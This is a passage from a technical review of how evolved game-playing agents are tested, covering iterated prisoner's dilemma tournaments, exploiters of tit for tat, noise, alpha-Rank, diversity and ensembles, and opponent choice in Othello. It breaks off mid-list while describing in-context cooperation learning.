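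| Downing's program | 597 | 601 |
| Joss | 225 | 213 |
| Random | 441 | 573 |
| Average over all 15 opponents, including itself | 504 | 500 |

Tit for tat owed its victory to a single opponent. Without Graaskamp's program, the runner-up would have averaged 514 and tit for tat 498.

The tournament format also affected which program won. Rapoport and colleagues divided the 15 programs into three groups of five in every possible way and had the group winners meet in a final. Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program but won only 11 percent of these tournaments, while the original runner-up won 30 percent. Tit for tat came last when programs were ranked by wins instead of points, and the two rankings were essentially unrelated (a correlation of −0.10).

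### An opponent optimized against the agent

All these opponents were chosen without reference to the agent being tested. A harsher test is to freeze the agent and search for the opponent that exploits it best.

For tit for tat, the search is short enough to do by hand. Tit for tat's next move depends only on the opponent's last one, so an optimal opponent needs only two rules, one for when tit for tat is about to cooperate and one for when it is about to defect. This leaves three patterns of play: cooperating throughout, defecting throughout, and alternating between defection and cooperation. If w is the chance of another round, their expected totals are as follows.

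| w | Cooperate throughout: 3/(1 − w) | Alternate: 5/(1 − w²) | Defect throughout: 5 + w/(1 − w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3.75 | 5.21 | 5.25 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 6.67 | 6 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 26.3 | 14 |

Alternating earns more than cooperating when 5/(1 − w²) > 3/(1 − w). Multiplying both sides by 1 − w² gives 5 > 3(1 + w), or w < 2/3. Always defecting earns more than cooperating only when w < 1/2. So no opponent gains by defecting if w is at least 2/3, that is, if matches last at least three rounds on average.

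An opponent can exploit tit for tat when w, the probability of another round, is below 2/3. At w = 0.5, an opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating, starting with defection, expects 6.67 points instead of the 6 it would get by always cooperating. Tit for tat's expected total falls from 6 to 3.33. A tester who tried only always defect would miss this weakness when w was between 1/2 and 2/3, because always defect earns less than cooperation in that range.

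An opponent can also hurt tit for tat without gaining anything. At w = 0.9, always defect holds it to 9 points instead of 30, although the defector gets only 14. The tester therefore has to decide whether the search should maximize the opponent's score or minimize the agent's. These goals are equivalent in a zero-sum game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. Maximizing the opponent's score tests whether the agent can be exploited for gain, while minimizing the agent's score tests how badly it can do.

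For a network that uses only the last round, the same kind of calculation covers four situations instead of two. For a recurrent network, the tester can evolve opponents against the frozen agent, but failing to find an exploiter does not prove that none exists. A weakness can be very specific, as when one prey robot neutralized a predator robot by circling it counterclockwise, which repeatedly triggered an attack that the prey could avoid. The cross-test happened to include this prey, whereas an optimizing search is designed to find such opponents.

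### Changing the rules of the match

An agent may also depend on the conditions in which it evolved. In the prisoner's dilemma, the most revealing change to those conditions is to add mistakes, because they trigger responses that cooperative players otherwise never use. The next table shows the average points per round when two copies of a strategy play a long match.

| Strategy | No mistakes | 1% of moves reversed at random |
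|---|---|---|
| Win-stay lose-shift | 3 | 2.95 |
| Tit for tat | 3 | 2.25 |
| Grim | 3 | 1.03 |

Match length matters most for agents that count rounds. The mutant that exploited tit for tat by defecting in the last round of a ten-round match averaged 3.2 points a round. If it defects from the tenth round onward in a 100-round match, it averages only 1.22, while a player that cooperates throughout averages 3.

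The same agent can be safe under some payoffs and exploitable under others. Chong and colleagues awarded 4 points instead of 3 for mutual cooperation, and with that change alone, exploiting tit for tat raises a player's score only when w is below 1/4. Rapoport and colleagues also argue that tit for tat's success depended partly on the payoffs Axelrod chose. An agent whose inputs are moves will play the same way under new payoffs, but one whose inputs are payoffs, like McNally and colleagues' networks, may play differently.

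### Common errors

The most basic error is to reuse test opponents. If they took part in evolution, even as members of an archive, they are no longer unfamiliar. Using them to choose the final agent is a subtler version of the same mistake, so the chosen agent needs a fresh test set. Suppose 30 agents each have an even chance of beating any opponent, and each plays 20 test opponents. The luckiest agent will win between 14 and 15 matches on average, a score that suggests a success rate of over 70 percent, but it would probably win only about ten matches against 20 new opponents.

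Another error is to rely on one good run. In Chong and colleagues' two-move game, every agent played all 32 possible opponents, so its score had no sampling error. Even so, the average win score of 19 had a 95 percent confidence interval of about ±9 over 30 runs, because the results varied so much between runs. With the same variation and only three runs, the interval would be roughly ±60 on a scale from 0 to 100. Chebyshev's inequality does not account for this uncertainty, since it covers only the choice of opponents.

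An average can also hide very low scores against particular opponents. Tit for tat averaged 504 points in Axelrod's tournament but scored only 225 against Joss, which mostly copies its opponent but sometimes defects without provocation. Those defections set off retaliation that left both players close to the score for constant mutual defection. Reporting the worst match, or the average of the worst tenth of matches, would reveal such a weakness.

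### When training fitness and test results disagree

Ge and Cheng (2026) compared training fitness with results in frozen contests in *Neuroevolution Arena*. Their world was a grid of 10,000 squares on which cells, each controlled by its own neural network, competed for space and energy. They trained small and large networks in three ways: by evolution alone, by reinforcement learning within each cell's lifetime, or by evolution for the first layer and learning for the rest. Cells reproduced and inherited weights under all three methods. Ge and Cheng ran each of the six combinations of network size and training method three times, for 50,000 generations per run.

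The researchers then saved one network from each run, switched off learning and mutation, and filled new grids with copies of two networks. The network that maintained the larger population over 5,000 steps won. Each combination played the other five in all three runs, for a total of 15 contests. The result of each contest is the average over three settings. The table shows the results for the small networks.

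| Training method | Fitness in training | Population in training | Frozen contests won, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution alone | 149,957 | 6,008 | 11 |
| Evolution and learning | 335,371 | 5,071 | 9 |
| Learning | 299,081 | 4,905 | 9 |

Networks trained by evolution alone had the lowest training fitness but won the most contests. This may be partly because the two scores measured different things. Training fitness rewarded individual cells for living long and reproducing, while the contests rewarded large populations, which these networks already had during training.

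The experiment shows that ranking agents by training fitness can give a different order from ranking them by frozen contests, but it was too small to show which method would usually win. The contests don't establish that evolution alone is best, since large networks trained that way won only 2 of their 15. Only 4 of the 15 pairs of combinations had the same winner in all three runs, close to the average of 3.75 expected from coin tosses. Ge and Cheng also matched each run only with the run of the same number, which left six of the nine possible pairings between any two combinations unplayed.

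In a second test, Ge and Cheng removed 97 percent of a population and counted it as recovered if it reached 5,000 cells within 1,000 steps. None of the 54 trials met that standard, so every method scored zero and the test could not rank them. Trying the threshold on a few spare agents first would have shown that it was too strict.

### Ranking agents that beat one another in a cycle

When agents beat one another in a cycle, a ranking by average results depends on which agents take part. In a tournament with one rock player, one scissors player and two paper players, scissors comes first only because it has an extra paper player to beat.

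Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, proposed a ranking based on evolution instead. For a game with one population, it works as follows:

1. Play the agents against one another and record the average results.
2. Imagine a population in which everyone uses the same agent. For each other agent, compute the chance that a single newcomer using it would eventually take over.
3. From these chances, compute the share of time that the population would spend on each agent in the long run.
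4. Rank the agents by their shares.

The parameter α controls how strongly the results affect the chance of a takeover. The researchers recommend raising it until the ranking stops changing.

In rock-paper-scissors, the method gives each move a share of one third. The shares stay equal even when uneven payoffs move the Nash equilibrium to 1/16, 5/8 and 5/16, because each move can still displace one other and be displaced by the third. The method therefore describes which agents persist rather than how often a player should use each one.

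Omidshafiei and colleagues also ranked 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero, saved at different stages of training. The final version ranked first with a share of 0.39, but a version saved after 86.4 percent of training ranked fifth, ahead of several later versions.

Like any tournament ranking, α-Rank ranks only the agents in its payoff table. In rock-paper-scissors, if paper is missing from the table, α-Rank gives all the weight to rock, because rock displaces scissors and nothing displaces rock.

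## Whether more diversity gave more robust strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma

In *Relationship between generalization and diversity in coevolutionary learning* (2009), Chong and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether diversity makes evolved players more robust. Earlier researchers had credited diversity with improving performance but had made little attempt to measure how diverse their populations were. Chong and colleagues measured both diversity and performance against unfamiliar opponents in the same runs. More diversity usually did not produce better individual players, but it did produce groups whose members beat different opponents.

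### The experiment

Players chose among four levels of cooperation: 1 (full cooperation), 1/3, −1/3 and −1 (full defection). The payoff in each round was

payoff = 2.5 − 0.5 · own move + 2 · opponent's move

Full mutual cooperation earned each player 4 points instead of the usual 3, while the other three basic payoffs stayed at 5, 1 and 0. The strategies were look-up tables, not neural networks. Each table had one entry for the first move and 16 for the possible combinations of moves in the previous round. Matches lasted 150 rounds, and populations of 30 evolved for 600 generations.

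The researchers ran eleven versions of the experiment, 30 times each. The plain version selected players by total payoff and gave each table entry a 5 percent chance of mutating. Four versions raised that chance to 10, 15, 20 or 25 percent. The other six changed how selection worked. Two used competitive fitness sharing, two used implicit fitness sharing, one used Pareto selection and one used reduced virulence.

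After each run, the researchers tested the five fittest players against 100,000 random strategies and 20 strong ones. They used the win score, which counts ties as losses. They also scored the five players together as an ideal ensemble, which beats an opponent if any of its members does.

### Individual players

The table shows average results for six of the versions. "Best individual" means the player with the highest fitness in the last generation. Diversity is the entropy of the fitness values, with a maximum of 3.4. For each kind of sharing, the table shows the version that sampled dissimilar opponents.

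| Method | Diversity | Best individual, random opponents | Ideal ensemble, random opponents | Best individual, strong opponents | Ideal ensemble, strong opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain co-evolution | 1.23 | 61.6 | 73.7 | 31.4 | 40.2 |
| Competitive sharing | 0.83 | 90.0 | 95.0 | 89.5 | 100.0 |
| Implicit sharing | 2.82 | 55.3 | 91.7 | 22.5 | 50.0 |
| Pareto selection | 2.42 | 69.4 | 91.6 | 36.0 | 63.8 |
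| Reduced virulence | 1.72 | 44.9 | 68.2 | 12.8 | 26.3 |
| 25% mutation rate | 3.34 | 46.8 | 81.9 | 17.7 | 49.0 |

Competitive sharing was the only method that significantly improved the best individual, and the only one in the table that had less diversity than plain co-evolution. Across all eleven versions, the rank correlation between diversity and the best individual's score against random opponents is −0.65. Without the two competitive-sharing versions, it is −0.35, which is too weak to show that diversity is harmful in general, given only nine averages.

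Two of the methods, reduced virulence and the highest mutation rate, probably made individuals worse. Their 95 percent confidence intervals lie entirely below the interval for plain co-evolution. Cartlidge and Bullock developed reduced virulence for two populations. In a single population, it penalizes the same players that the designer hopes to keep.

Fitness within the population was also a poor predictor of robustness. Averaged over the eleven versions, the fittest player's score against random opponents was only 0.4 points higher than the mean for the top five, so picking one of the five at random would have worked almost as well.

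### Groups of specialists

With implicit sharing, the top five players each beat 53.6 percent of the random opponents on average, but 91.7 percent of the opponents lost to at least one of the five, so the players had specialized. With plain co-evolution, the top five mostly beat the same opponents, so the ensemble scored only 12 points more than the best individual, compared with 36 under implicit sharing.

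Diversity predicted the ensemble's advantage over the best individual well, with a rank correlation of 0.85 across the eleven versions. The correlation is still 0.73 excluding competitive sharing, whose individuals had little room for improvement. Kumar and colleagues' Core War specialists showed a similar gap, since each covered few opponents but together they covered nearly all.

The ensemble's score also depended on how implicit sharing chose opponents during evolution. The score was 91.7 when it chose dissimilar opponents and 79.0 when it sampled them at random.

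The evidence is weaker for strong opponents. Against them, the ensembles from implicit sharing and from the highest mutation rate scored about 9 points more than the plain ensemble, but neither difference was statistically significant. Only Pareto selection and competitive sharing produced significantly better ensembles on that test.

All the ensemble scores are upper limits, because they assume that someone always picks the right member for each opponent. Suppose a real selection rule makes the ideal choice in a share q of matches and picks a member at random in the rest. Against random opponents, the implicit-sharing ensemble would then score

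53.6 + 38.1q

It would do better than plain co-evolution's best individual if q were above 0.21, but q would have to be about 0.96 for it to match the best individual from competitive sharing.

### Choosing a specialist in practice

In the 1990s, Darwen and Yao had already evolved specialists with implicit sharing and tested a "gating algorithm" to choose among them. The algorithm tries to identify which of several strong strategies the opponent is using, then plays the specialist that does best against it.

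In *A Gentle Introduction to Evolutionary Computation*, Yao gives results, averaged over 30 runs, for players that remembered four rounds. Their opponents were the 25 best strategies from a separate search.

| Player | Matches won | Matches tied | Own points per round | Opponent's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best individual | 36.0% | 5.9% | 1.32 | 1.51 |
| Specialists with the gating algorithm | 64.3% | 5.9% | 1.52 | 1.23 |

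A second kind of best individual, probably evolved without sharing, won 34.3 percent. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from choosing among players rather than from better individuals. Darwen and Yao drew the same conclusion in *Automatic modularization by speciation* (1996). In *Speciation as automatic categorical modularization* (1997), they reported that their system also outperformed tit for tat against unseen opponents. If they counted wins, tit for tat would be easy to outperform, because it never scores more than its opponent.

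The gating algorithm raised the players' own scores by 0.20 points and lowered their opponents' by 0.28, which shows that a real rule can capture some of an ensemble's potential, at least for winning matches. The two sides together earned slightly less, however, so the results do not show that the rule can establish cooperation. If the payoffs were the usual ones, about three quarters of the rounds or more must have ended in mutual defection.

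Choosing a specialist is harder when cooperation matters, because identifying the opponent can end its cooperation. Suppose an ensemble contains tit for tat and always defect, and its opponent is equally likely to be always cooperate or grim. With Chong and colleagues' payoffs and 150 rounds, choosing the better specialist for each opponent earns 750 points against always cooperate and 600 against grim, an average of 675. But both opponents cooperate until someone defects, so the only way to tell them apart is to defect, after which grim never cooperates again. A rule that doesn't know the opponent in advance does best by cooperating until the last round and then defecting, which earns 601.

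Practice matches would solve this problem if the opponent started afresh each match, because the agent could try every specialist before the match that counts.

Other ways of combining networks do not transfer easily to games. *Evolving Artificial Neural Network Ensembles* (Islam and Yao, 2008) describes three rules for groups of networks that classified data: averaging the outputs, taking a majority vote, and following the network with the strongest output. The last rule did slightly better than the others on diabetes data and on credit card applications, where it was right in 86.5 percent of test cases, compared with 85.7 percent for voting and 85.5 percent for averaging.

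In the prisoner's dilemma, a strong output doesn't mean a move is good. The tit-for-tat network with weights (10, 0, 0) produces totals ten times as large as the one with weights (1, 0, 0), but they play identically. Voting can also leave the specialists with no influence. If always cooperate, always defect and tit for tat vote on every move, the first two cancel each other out and the majority always plays tit for tat.

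### Counting wins rewards defection

Subtracting one player's payoff from the other's shows what it takes to win a match:

own payoff − opponent's payoff = 2.5 · (opponent's move − own move)

A player therefore outscores its opponent exactly when it cooperates less over the whole match. Chong and colleagues were nearly right to conclude that always defect must have the highest possible score on their test. Always defect beats every opponent that ever plays anything but full defection against it. A random strategy avoids losing to it only if its first move is −1 and it answers mutual full defection with −1. The chance of that is 1/16, so always defect scores 93.75.

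Because ties count as losses, a player can do slightly better by opening with −1/3 and fully defecting from then on. This scores 96.5, since the opening leads some of the remaining opponents to cooperate later.

Always defect, which ignores its opponent, scores higher on this test than the average for the best individual under any of the eleven methods. It also scores higher than every ideal ensemble except those from competitive sharing, so it does better than five specialists from implicit sharing with a perfect selection rule. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a player or group can adapt to different opponents.

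Chong and colleagues found that competitive sharing succeeded by evolving near-constant defection. Diverse behavior therefore can't explain the method's success. The tables differed more from one another than under plain co-evolution, with an average distance of 0.31 instead of 0.18, but mainly in entries that were never used in a match. The entropy of fitness fell from 1.23 to 0.83 in one version and was almost unchanged, at 1.20, in the other.

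The comparison also changed two things at once. Plain co-evolution selected players by payoff, while competitive sharing selected them by wins and shared the credit for those wins. The researchers also scored the test by wins. A fairer comparison would include a version that selected players by wins without sharing the credit. Without it, we can't tell how much of competitive sharing's 28-point lead over plain co-evolution came from sharing and how much from counting wins.

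### What would change if payoff were scored

Under the win score, a player that always defects gets full marks for beating tit for tat 154 points to 149 over 150 rounds, while a player that cooperates with tit for tat gets nothing for tying at 600 points each.

The two-move version of the game is small enough to check a strategy against every opponent that remembers one round. The next table uses Chong and colleagues' payoffs of 5, 4, 1 and 0.

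| Agent | Share of the 32 strategies it outscores | Points per round against all 32 | Points per round against grim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 75% | 3.00 | 1 |
| Grim | 47% | 3.25 | 4 |
| Tit for tat | 0% | 2.75 | 4 |

Scoring by payoff moves grim ahead of always defect, even though many of the 32 opponents are easy to exploit. The difference is much larger against an opponent that retaliates. If the four-level game were scored by payoff, the defectors from competitive sharing would therefore probably lose much of their lead, especially against strong opponents that reward cooperation.

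Counting only defeats as losses would be a smaller change. *Nice Invincible Strategy for the Average-Payoff IPD* (Wang and Lin, 2020) studies strategies that never have a lower average payoff than their opponent. Always defect meets this standard, and so does tit for tat in an endless match, because tit for tat never falls more than 5 points behind in total. A score based on avoiding defeat would rate the two equally, although they earn very different payoffs with a cooperative partner.

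Studies of other strategies also suggest that near-constant defection would do poorly on a payoff test. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Properties of Winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Strategies* (2025) describes thousands of simulated tournaments with more than 195 strategies. The successful ones reciprocated, adapted to their surroundings and did not defect first. Most of the strategies that Harper and colleagues trained for average payoff did not defect first either.

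We can't tell from these tournaments whether diversity would help co-evolving players earn higher payoffs. Implicit sharing and Pareto selection might produce individuals that do better on a payoff test, or they might again produce specialists that need a good selection rule. Chong and colleagues expected diversity to remain useful for ensembles under other scores, but did not test this in the study.

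### Would networks behave the same way?

Chong and colleagues used look-up tables rather than neural networks, partly because filling in a table at random makes every strategy equally likely. Darwen and Yao's specialists were not networks either. Islam and Yao think the approach applies equally well to networks, but the prisoner's dilemma results they describe come from rule-based players.

The tendency toward defection would probably carry over from tables to networks, because competitive sharing would probably find constant defection at least as easily with networks. A four-level table defects against everyone only if five particular entries are all −1, which happens in one random table in 1,024. A network does so if its constant term is negative enough to outweigh its other inputs.

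It is harder to predict whether networks would specialize as much. Mutating a table entry affects the response to only one history, whereas mutating a network's weight can affect the responses to many histories or none. Higher mutation rates could therefore produce a different mixture of specialists. A useful replication would measure differences in moves, score payoffs as well as wins, and test a real selection rule on opponents that weren't used to design it.

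*Why Playing Against Diverse and Challenging Opponents Speeds up Coevolution* (2025) is the closest recent work, though it is not a replication. It analyzes combinatorial games, in which one player wins and the other loses. It proves that one evolutionary algorithm will very probably find an optimal strategy for a particular game within on the order of n² log³ n matches, where n is the size of the problem. The algorithm samples strategies at random and gradually shifts its sampling probabilities toward those that do well. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, no strategy is best against every opponent, so faster search would not by itself make players more robust.

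## Evolving against one another compared with fixed or random opponents

A player's fitness can come from matches against the evolving population, a fixed set of opponents, or strategies drawn at random each generation. An evolving population can supply strong opponents, but it may stop testing a skill that its members no longer need. A fixed set always tests the same skills. Random strategies are varied, but few play well. Researchers have compared these sources in the prisoner's dilemma and the board game Othello, and their ranking often changed with the choice of test opponents.

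### Adding one expert to the population

Darwen and Yao evolved strategies in a round robin, then tested them against opponents from outside the population. The populations had nearly always converged by about generation 250, and cooperation almost always became dominant. When a population of naive cooperators was exploited by a strategy that defected first, the average score fell suddenly. It recovered when less naive cooperators emerged and did well against the exploiter.

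Darwen and Yao reduced this naivety by having every member of the population also play one strong strategy that never changed. The resulting players did better against the opponents in the round robin and, more importantly, against opponents outside it. They also tried placing expert strategies in the starting population. This worked best when they added only a few, which left the population with plenty of genetic variety.

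The effect of the extra match depends on the expert. The table shows what three strategies would earn in a ten-round match against three possible experts. The "prober" defects in the first round and cooperates in the next two. If its opponent defected in the second round, the prober then plays tit for tat. Otherwise it defects for the rest of the match.

| Expert | Always cooperate | Always defect | Tit for tat |
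|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 14 | 30 |
| Always defect | 0 | 10 | 9 |
| Prober | 6 | 18 | 29 |

Of these three experts, only the prober favors tit for tat over both alternatives.

### Evolving against a library

Harper and colleagues used only fixed opponents, the more than 170 strategies then in the Axelrod library. They evolved networks, look-up tables and state machines to maximize average payoff. They also trained a few tables of probabilities with a particle swarm, a method that moves a group of candidates toward the best solutions found so far.

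In their tournament of 176 strategies, with matches of 200 rounds, trained strategies took the top eleven places. Evolution produced eight of these and particle swarm optimization produced three. The best strategy designed by a person, the Desired Belief Strategy (DBS), came twelfth. It analyzes its opponent during the match. Tit for tat did not win any of the tournament's 50,000 repetitions.

A second tournament reversed 5 percent of moves at random. The table compares average points per round in the two tournaments.

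| Strategy | No noise | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Five-unit network, evolved without noise | 2.912 | 2.410 |
| Five-unit network, evolved with noise | 2.864 | 2.534 |
| 16-state machine, evolved without noise | 2.952 | 2.375 |
| 16-state machine, evolved with noise | 2.919 | 2.515 |
| DBS, designed by people | 2.857 | 2.573 |

DBS came first in the noisy tournament, followed by the network and the state machine that had evolved with noise. Evolving with noise raised the network's score by 0.124 points in the noisy tournament and lowered it by 0.048 in the tournament without noise. However, each row describes a single evolved strategy, so repeating the tournament can't show how much the results would vary between runs of evolution.

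The network that had evolved without noise still came fourth in the noisy tournament, so its skill did not depend entirely on error-free play. It outscored an average of 138 opponents there, up from 43 without noise. The network evolved with noise outscored only 75 but earned more points. The network evolved without noise probably responded to accidental defections with long retaliation, which can win a match while lowering both players' scores.

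Noise did more damage to the evolved look-up table that had come first in the original tournament. It finished outside the top 15 in the noisy one. The table used the opponent's first two moves and the last two rounds, and Harper and colleagues suggest that such a short record makes it hard to distinguish mistakes from deliberate probing or retaliation.

### What success against a known field shows

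The main objection to the library result is that many of the test opponents were also used in training. The tournament shows that evolution can produce excellent players against known opponents, but it is much weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. Axelrod had the same doubt about his players that exploited one of eight fixed strategies, although a library of more than 170 makes such narrow specialization less likely.

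Harper and colleagues had trained most of their strategies on an earlier version of the library, which lacked DBS and several other opponents, so part of the field was new to those strategies. But the tournament averages combine old and new opponents, so a high average could hide poor play against the new ones. For example, if ten of a strategy's 175 opponents were new and it earned a full point less per round against them than against the rest, its overall average would fall by only 0.06.

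Harper and colleagues report that the leading strategies sometimes swap ranks as the library grows, and that the best settings depend on the opponents. A stronger test would set aside part of the library before training and report scores against only that part.

Later tournaments support the general style of play more than they support any particular evolved strategy. The successful strategies in the Max Planck Institute's simulations also did not defect first. But tit for tat's success in Axelrod's second tournament depended on a favorable set of opponents, which is a reason to be cautious about individual winners.

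### Selecting players with random opponents

Using random strategies as opponents avoids the need to choose a library. In *Improving Generalization Performance in Co-evolutionary Learning* (2012), Chong, Tiňo and colleagues drew a new random sample of opponents every generation and measured each player's fitness by its results against that sample. They compared this method with ordinary co-evolution in a prisoner's dilemma with three levels of cooperation.

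The players were look-up tables with a memory of one round. Populations of 50 evolved for 300 generations, with 30 runs per method. Both methods selected players by the share of opponents they outscored, counting ties as losses. The game is small enough to calculate each final player's exact score against every possible strategy. The table gives these scores as percentages, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the averages.

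| Opponents used for selection | Average | Lowest run | Highest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evolving population | 87.3 ± 2.3 | 55.3 | 90.1 |
| 50 random strategies | 90.0 ± 0.5 | 88.9 | 91.4 |
| 500 random strategies | 90.9 ± 0.3 | 88.9 | 91.4 |
| 50,000 random strategies | 90.9 ± 0.4 | 88.9 | 91.4 |

The sample of 50 required as many matches per player as the round robin, so its advantage did not come from extra computation. Random opponents also prevented the large swings in performance that occurred during co-evolution. Increasing the sample from 50 to 500 helped a little, and larger samples added almost nothing.

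However, the players had mainly learned to defect. A player that always defects outscores eight in nine random strategies, for a score of 88.9, the same as the lowest run. A player that opens with the middle level of cooperation and then always defects scores 91.4, the same as the highest run. Chong and colleagues inspected the evolved strategies and found that they always or almost always defected.

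The test's design also favored training against random opponents. The training samples came from the same collection of strategies as the test, so selection directly rewarded what the test measured. Drawing a new sample each generation prevents players from specializing against a few opponents, but it does not prepare them for a tournament in which strong opponents are common.

### Strong opponents change the ranking

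Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues tested this limitation in Othello in *Improving Coevolution by Random Sampling* (2013). Two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board, and each move flips the opponent's discs that it encloses in a line. The player with more discs at the end wins.

Their players were very simple networks, each a single unit with one weight per square. The unit scored the position after each legal move, and the player chose the move with the best score. The researchers compared five sources of opponents, running each method 120 times with a million games per run. In the mixed versions, half of each player's opponents were random and half came from an evolving population.

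They tested the final players against random opponents and then in a tournament among the five methods. *The Performance Profile* (Jaśkowski, Liskowski and colleagues, 2016) later made a similar comparison in a prisoner's dilemma with nine levels of cooperation. It scored a win as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0, regardless of the payoffs. The table gives all scores as percentages.

| Opponents used for selection | Othello, against random opponents | Othello, tournament among methods | Prisoner's dilemma, against random opponents |
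|---|---|---|---|
| Random strategies only | 86.5 | 47.7 | 96.8 |
| One population | 80.3 | 50.0 | 92.6 |
| One population and random strategies | 83.6 | 54.9 | 98.3 |
| A separate population of opponents | 80.0 | 46.2 | 90.9 |
| A separate population and random strategies | 86.4 | 51.3 | 95.6 |

Players selected only by their results against random opponents tied for the best Othello score against such opponents but came fourth in the tournament. Players from a single population scored lower against random opponents but placed higher in the tournament. The method that mixed one population with random strategies won the tournament, beating each of the other four methods.

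To find where the difference arose, the researchers grouped test opponents by how well they did against random strategies. They then plotted each player's scores against each group and called the graph a performance profile. In Othello, selection on random opponents produced players that did well against weak and average opponents but fell behind as opponents got stronger. Strong players are so rare in a random sample that poor results against them hardly affect a player's average score.

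The same weakness appeared in the prisoner's dilemma. Jaśkowski and colleagues evolved strong opponents separately, because random sampling rarely finds them. Against the strongest group, players selected only by their results against random strategies scored 17 to 26 percentage points lower than players from the other four methods. The method that combined opponents from one population with random strategies did best against opponents of every strength.

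Random opponents may have left this gap because so few of them defect constantly. Against a player that always defects, only one random strategy in 81 also defects fully in every round, so a sample of 50 has a 54 percent chance of containing none. A player that responds badly to unbroken defection therefore often goes unpunished. When selection rewards wins, an evolving population is likely to contain many near-constant defectors, which test this response in every generation.

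The score again rewards defection. A player that always defects would score 99.4 against random opponents, more than the average for any of the five methods. The experiment therefore compares how well each method produced players that win matches, and gives little evidence of how well it would produce players that cooperate profitably.

Mixing the two sources helped in both of these games but not in Chong and colleagues' experiment with three levels of cooperation. There, random opponents alone already brought players close to the highest score in any run, so mixing could add little. Chong and colleagues also measured success only against random strategies, where skill against strong opponents matters little.

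It is less clear why weak random opponents improve players that are already strong. Jaśkowski and colleagues generated 500,000 random Othello players, and none scored as high as 80 percent against other random players. The researchers suggest that these opponents prevent forgetting, but their experiment did not test this.

### One fixed opponent in Othello

A fixed set of opponents is riskiest when it contains only one. *On Scalability, Generalization, and Hybridization of Coevolutionary Learning* (Szubert, Jaśkowski and Krawiec, 2013) compared Othello players evolved against a standard hand-made player with players evolved against one another. In games against the hand-made player, both sides made a random move 10 percent of the time to add variety. Each method had 24 runs of three million games.

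These players used larger networks, with up to 8,748 weights, which added up stored values for small groups of squares. In two of the methods, evolution changed which squares the network used, while temporal difference learning set the weights. In this gradient method, a player practices against itself and adjusts each evaluation toward the next one. The two methods differed only in the opponents used to measure fitness, which were the hand-made player in one and the rest of the population in the other.

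| Test opponents, for the largest network | Selected against the hand-made player | Selected against one another |
|---|---|---|
| The hand-made player | About 80% | 65–70% |
| Players from all methods in the study | Lower score | Highest score of all methods |
| The 14 best entries from an online league | Lower score | About 5–10 percentage points higher |

The players selected against one another did worse against the hand-made player but better against all other opponents. One player from the other method scored 87.1 percent against the hand-made player and placed first in the online league, which ranked entries by their results against that player. The league ranking therefore favored specialization against a single opponent, which the other two tests revealed.

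The gap was even larger for players evolved against the hand-made opponent without gradient learning. They did about as well against that opponent as the players selected against one another with gradient learning, but won only about 10 percent of their games in the tournament among methods.

Co-evolution without gradient learning also failed with large networks. Over three million games, players with the largest network improved by only a few percentage points against the hand-made player, and players with the smallest network beat them. Szubert and colleagues think random mutation could not search so many weights effectively. When gradient learning set the weights instead, the co-evolved players with larger networks were stronger.

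Harper and colleagues' library may not cause the same degree of specialization, because its more than 170 strategies provide much more variety than randomizing one player's moves. Their five-unit network also had only about 90 weights, so the difficulty of mutating thousands of weights may not have affected it.

### Why the Othello studies seem to disagree

Some of these studies favor random opponents, while others favor co-evolution. Much of the disagreement comes from how they tested the players. In *Multi-Criteria Comparison of Coevolution and Temporal Difference Learning on Othello*, Jaśkowski, Szubert and Liskowski (2014) compared temporal difference learning through self-play with a method that combined co-evolution and random opponents. Each method had 100 runs of two million games, and all players used the simple 64-weight network.

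| Test | Co-evolution with random opponents | Temporal difference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Random opponents | 87.0% | 87.3% |
| Hand-made player | 32.3% | 46.1% |
| Each other | 21.2% | 78.8% |

Co-evolution and temporal difference learning tied against random opponents, but temporal difference learning won nearly four fifths of the points when their players met. The co-evolved players did better against the weakest opponents and worse against strong ones, and these differences canceled out in the test against random opponents. The researchers had chosen the settings for both methods by their results against random opponents, so another choice might have produced different players.

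The search method matters too. Co-evolution with random mutation did badly with Szubert and colleagues' large networks, but the same source of opponents produced their best general players when gradient learning set the weights. Co-evolution can therefore do badly because of how the program changes networks, even if the opponents are suitable.

Cycling may also cause poor results. *Coevolving Game-Playing Agents* (Samothrakis, Lucas and colleagues, 2013) identifies it as one of the main reasons that co-evolution tends to produce mediocre players. The paper introduces ways to measure cycling in a population and an algorithm that tries to minimize it in zero-sum games. In Othello, the algorithm found extremely strong players that used the same simple kind of evaluation as the 64-weight network. The weak results of an ordinary round robin therefore do not show what co-evolution can achieve with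 better control of cycling.

Othello can't show which source of opponents leads to cooperation, because one player's gain is always the other's loss. The prisoner's dilemma experiments with random opponents can't either, because they selected players by wins.

### Learning to cooperate with a mixture of opponents

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used gradients to train neural networks to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. They scored the networks by payoff and matched them against a mix of learning and random opponents. Each network could use the whole history of the match to choose its next move, so it could adapt to an opponent without changing its weights, which the researchers call in-context learning.

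Each agent played half of its matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. Each fixed strategy had five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first move and one for each possible result of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of opponent they faced. The learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both training methods tested.

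Two further versions of the experiment ended in mutual defection. In one, the agents trained only against another learner. In the other, they still met varied opponents, but were told at the start of each match whether the opponent was a learner and, if not, what its strategy was. The agents therefore avoided mutual defection only when they met varied opponents and had to work out from the history whom they were playing.

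This ability helps a player score more against random opponents. Always defecting averages 3 points a round against the 32 one-round strategies of the ordinary game, while a player that used the best reply to each strategy from the start would average 3.53. Real players score less than 3.53 because they first have to identify the opponent.

Weis and colleagues explain the rise of cooperation in three steps, each of which they tested separately:

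1. **Adaptation.** An agent trained only against random fixed strategies learned to identify its opponent and move toward the best reply during the match.
2. **Extortion.** The researchers froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to make cooperation the first agent's best available reply while taking a larger share of the points.
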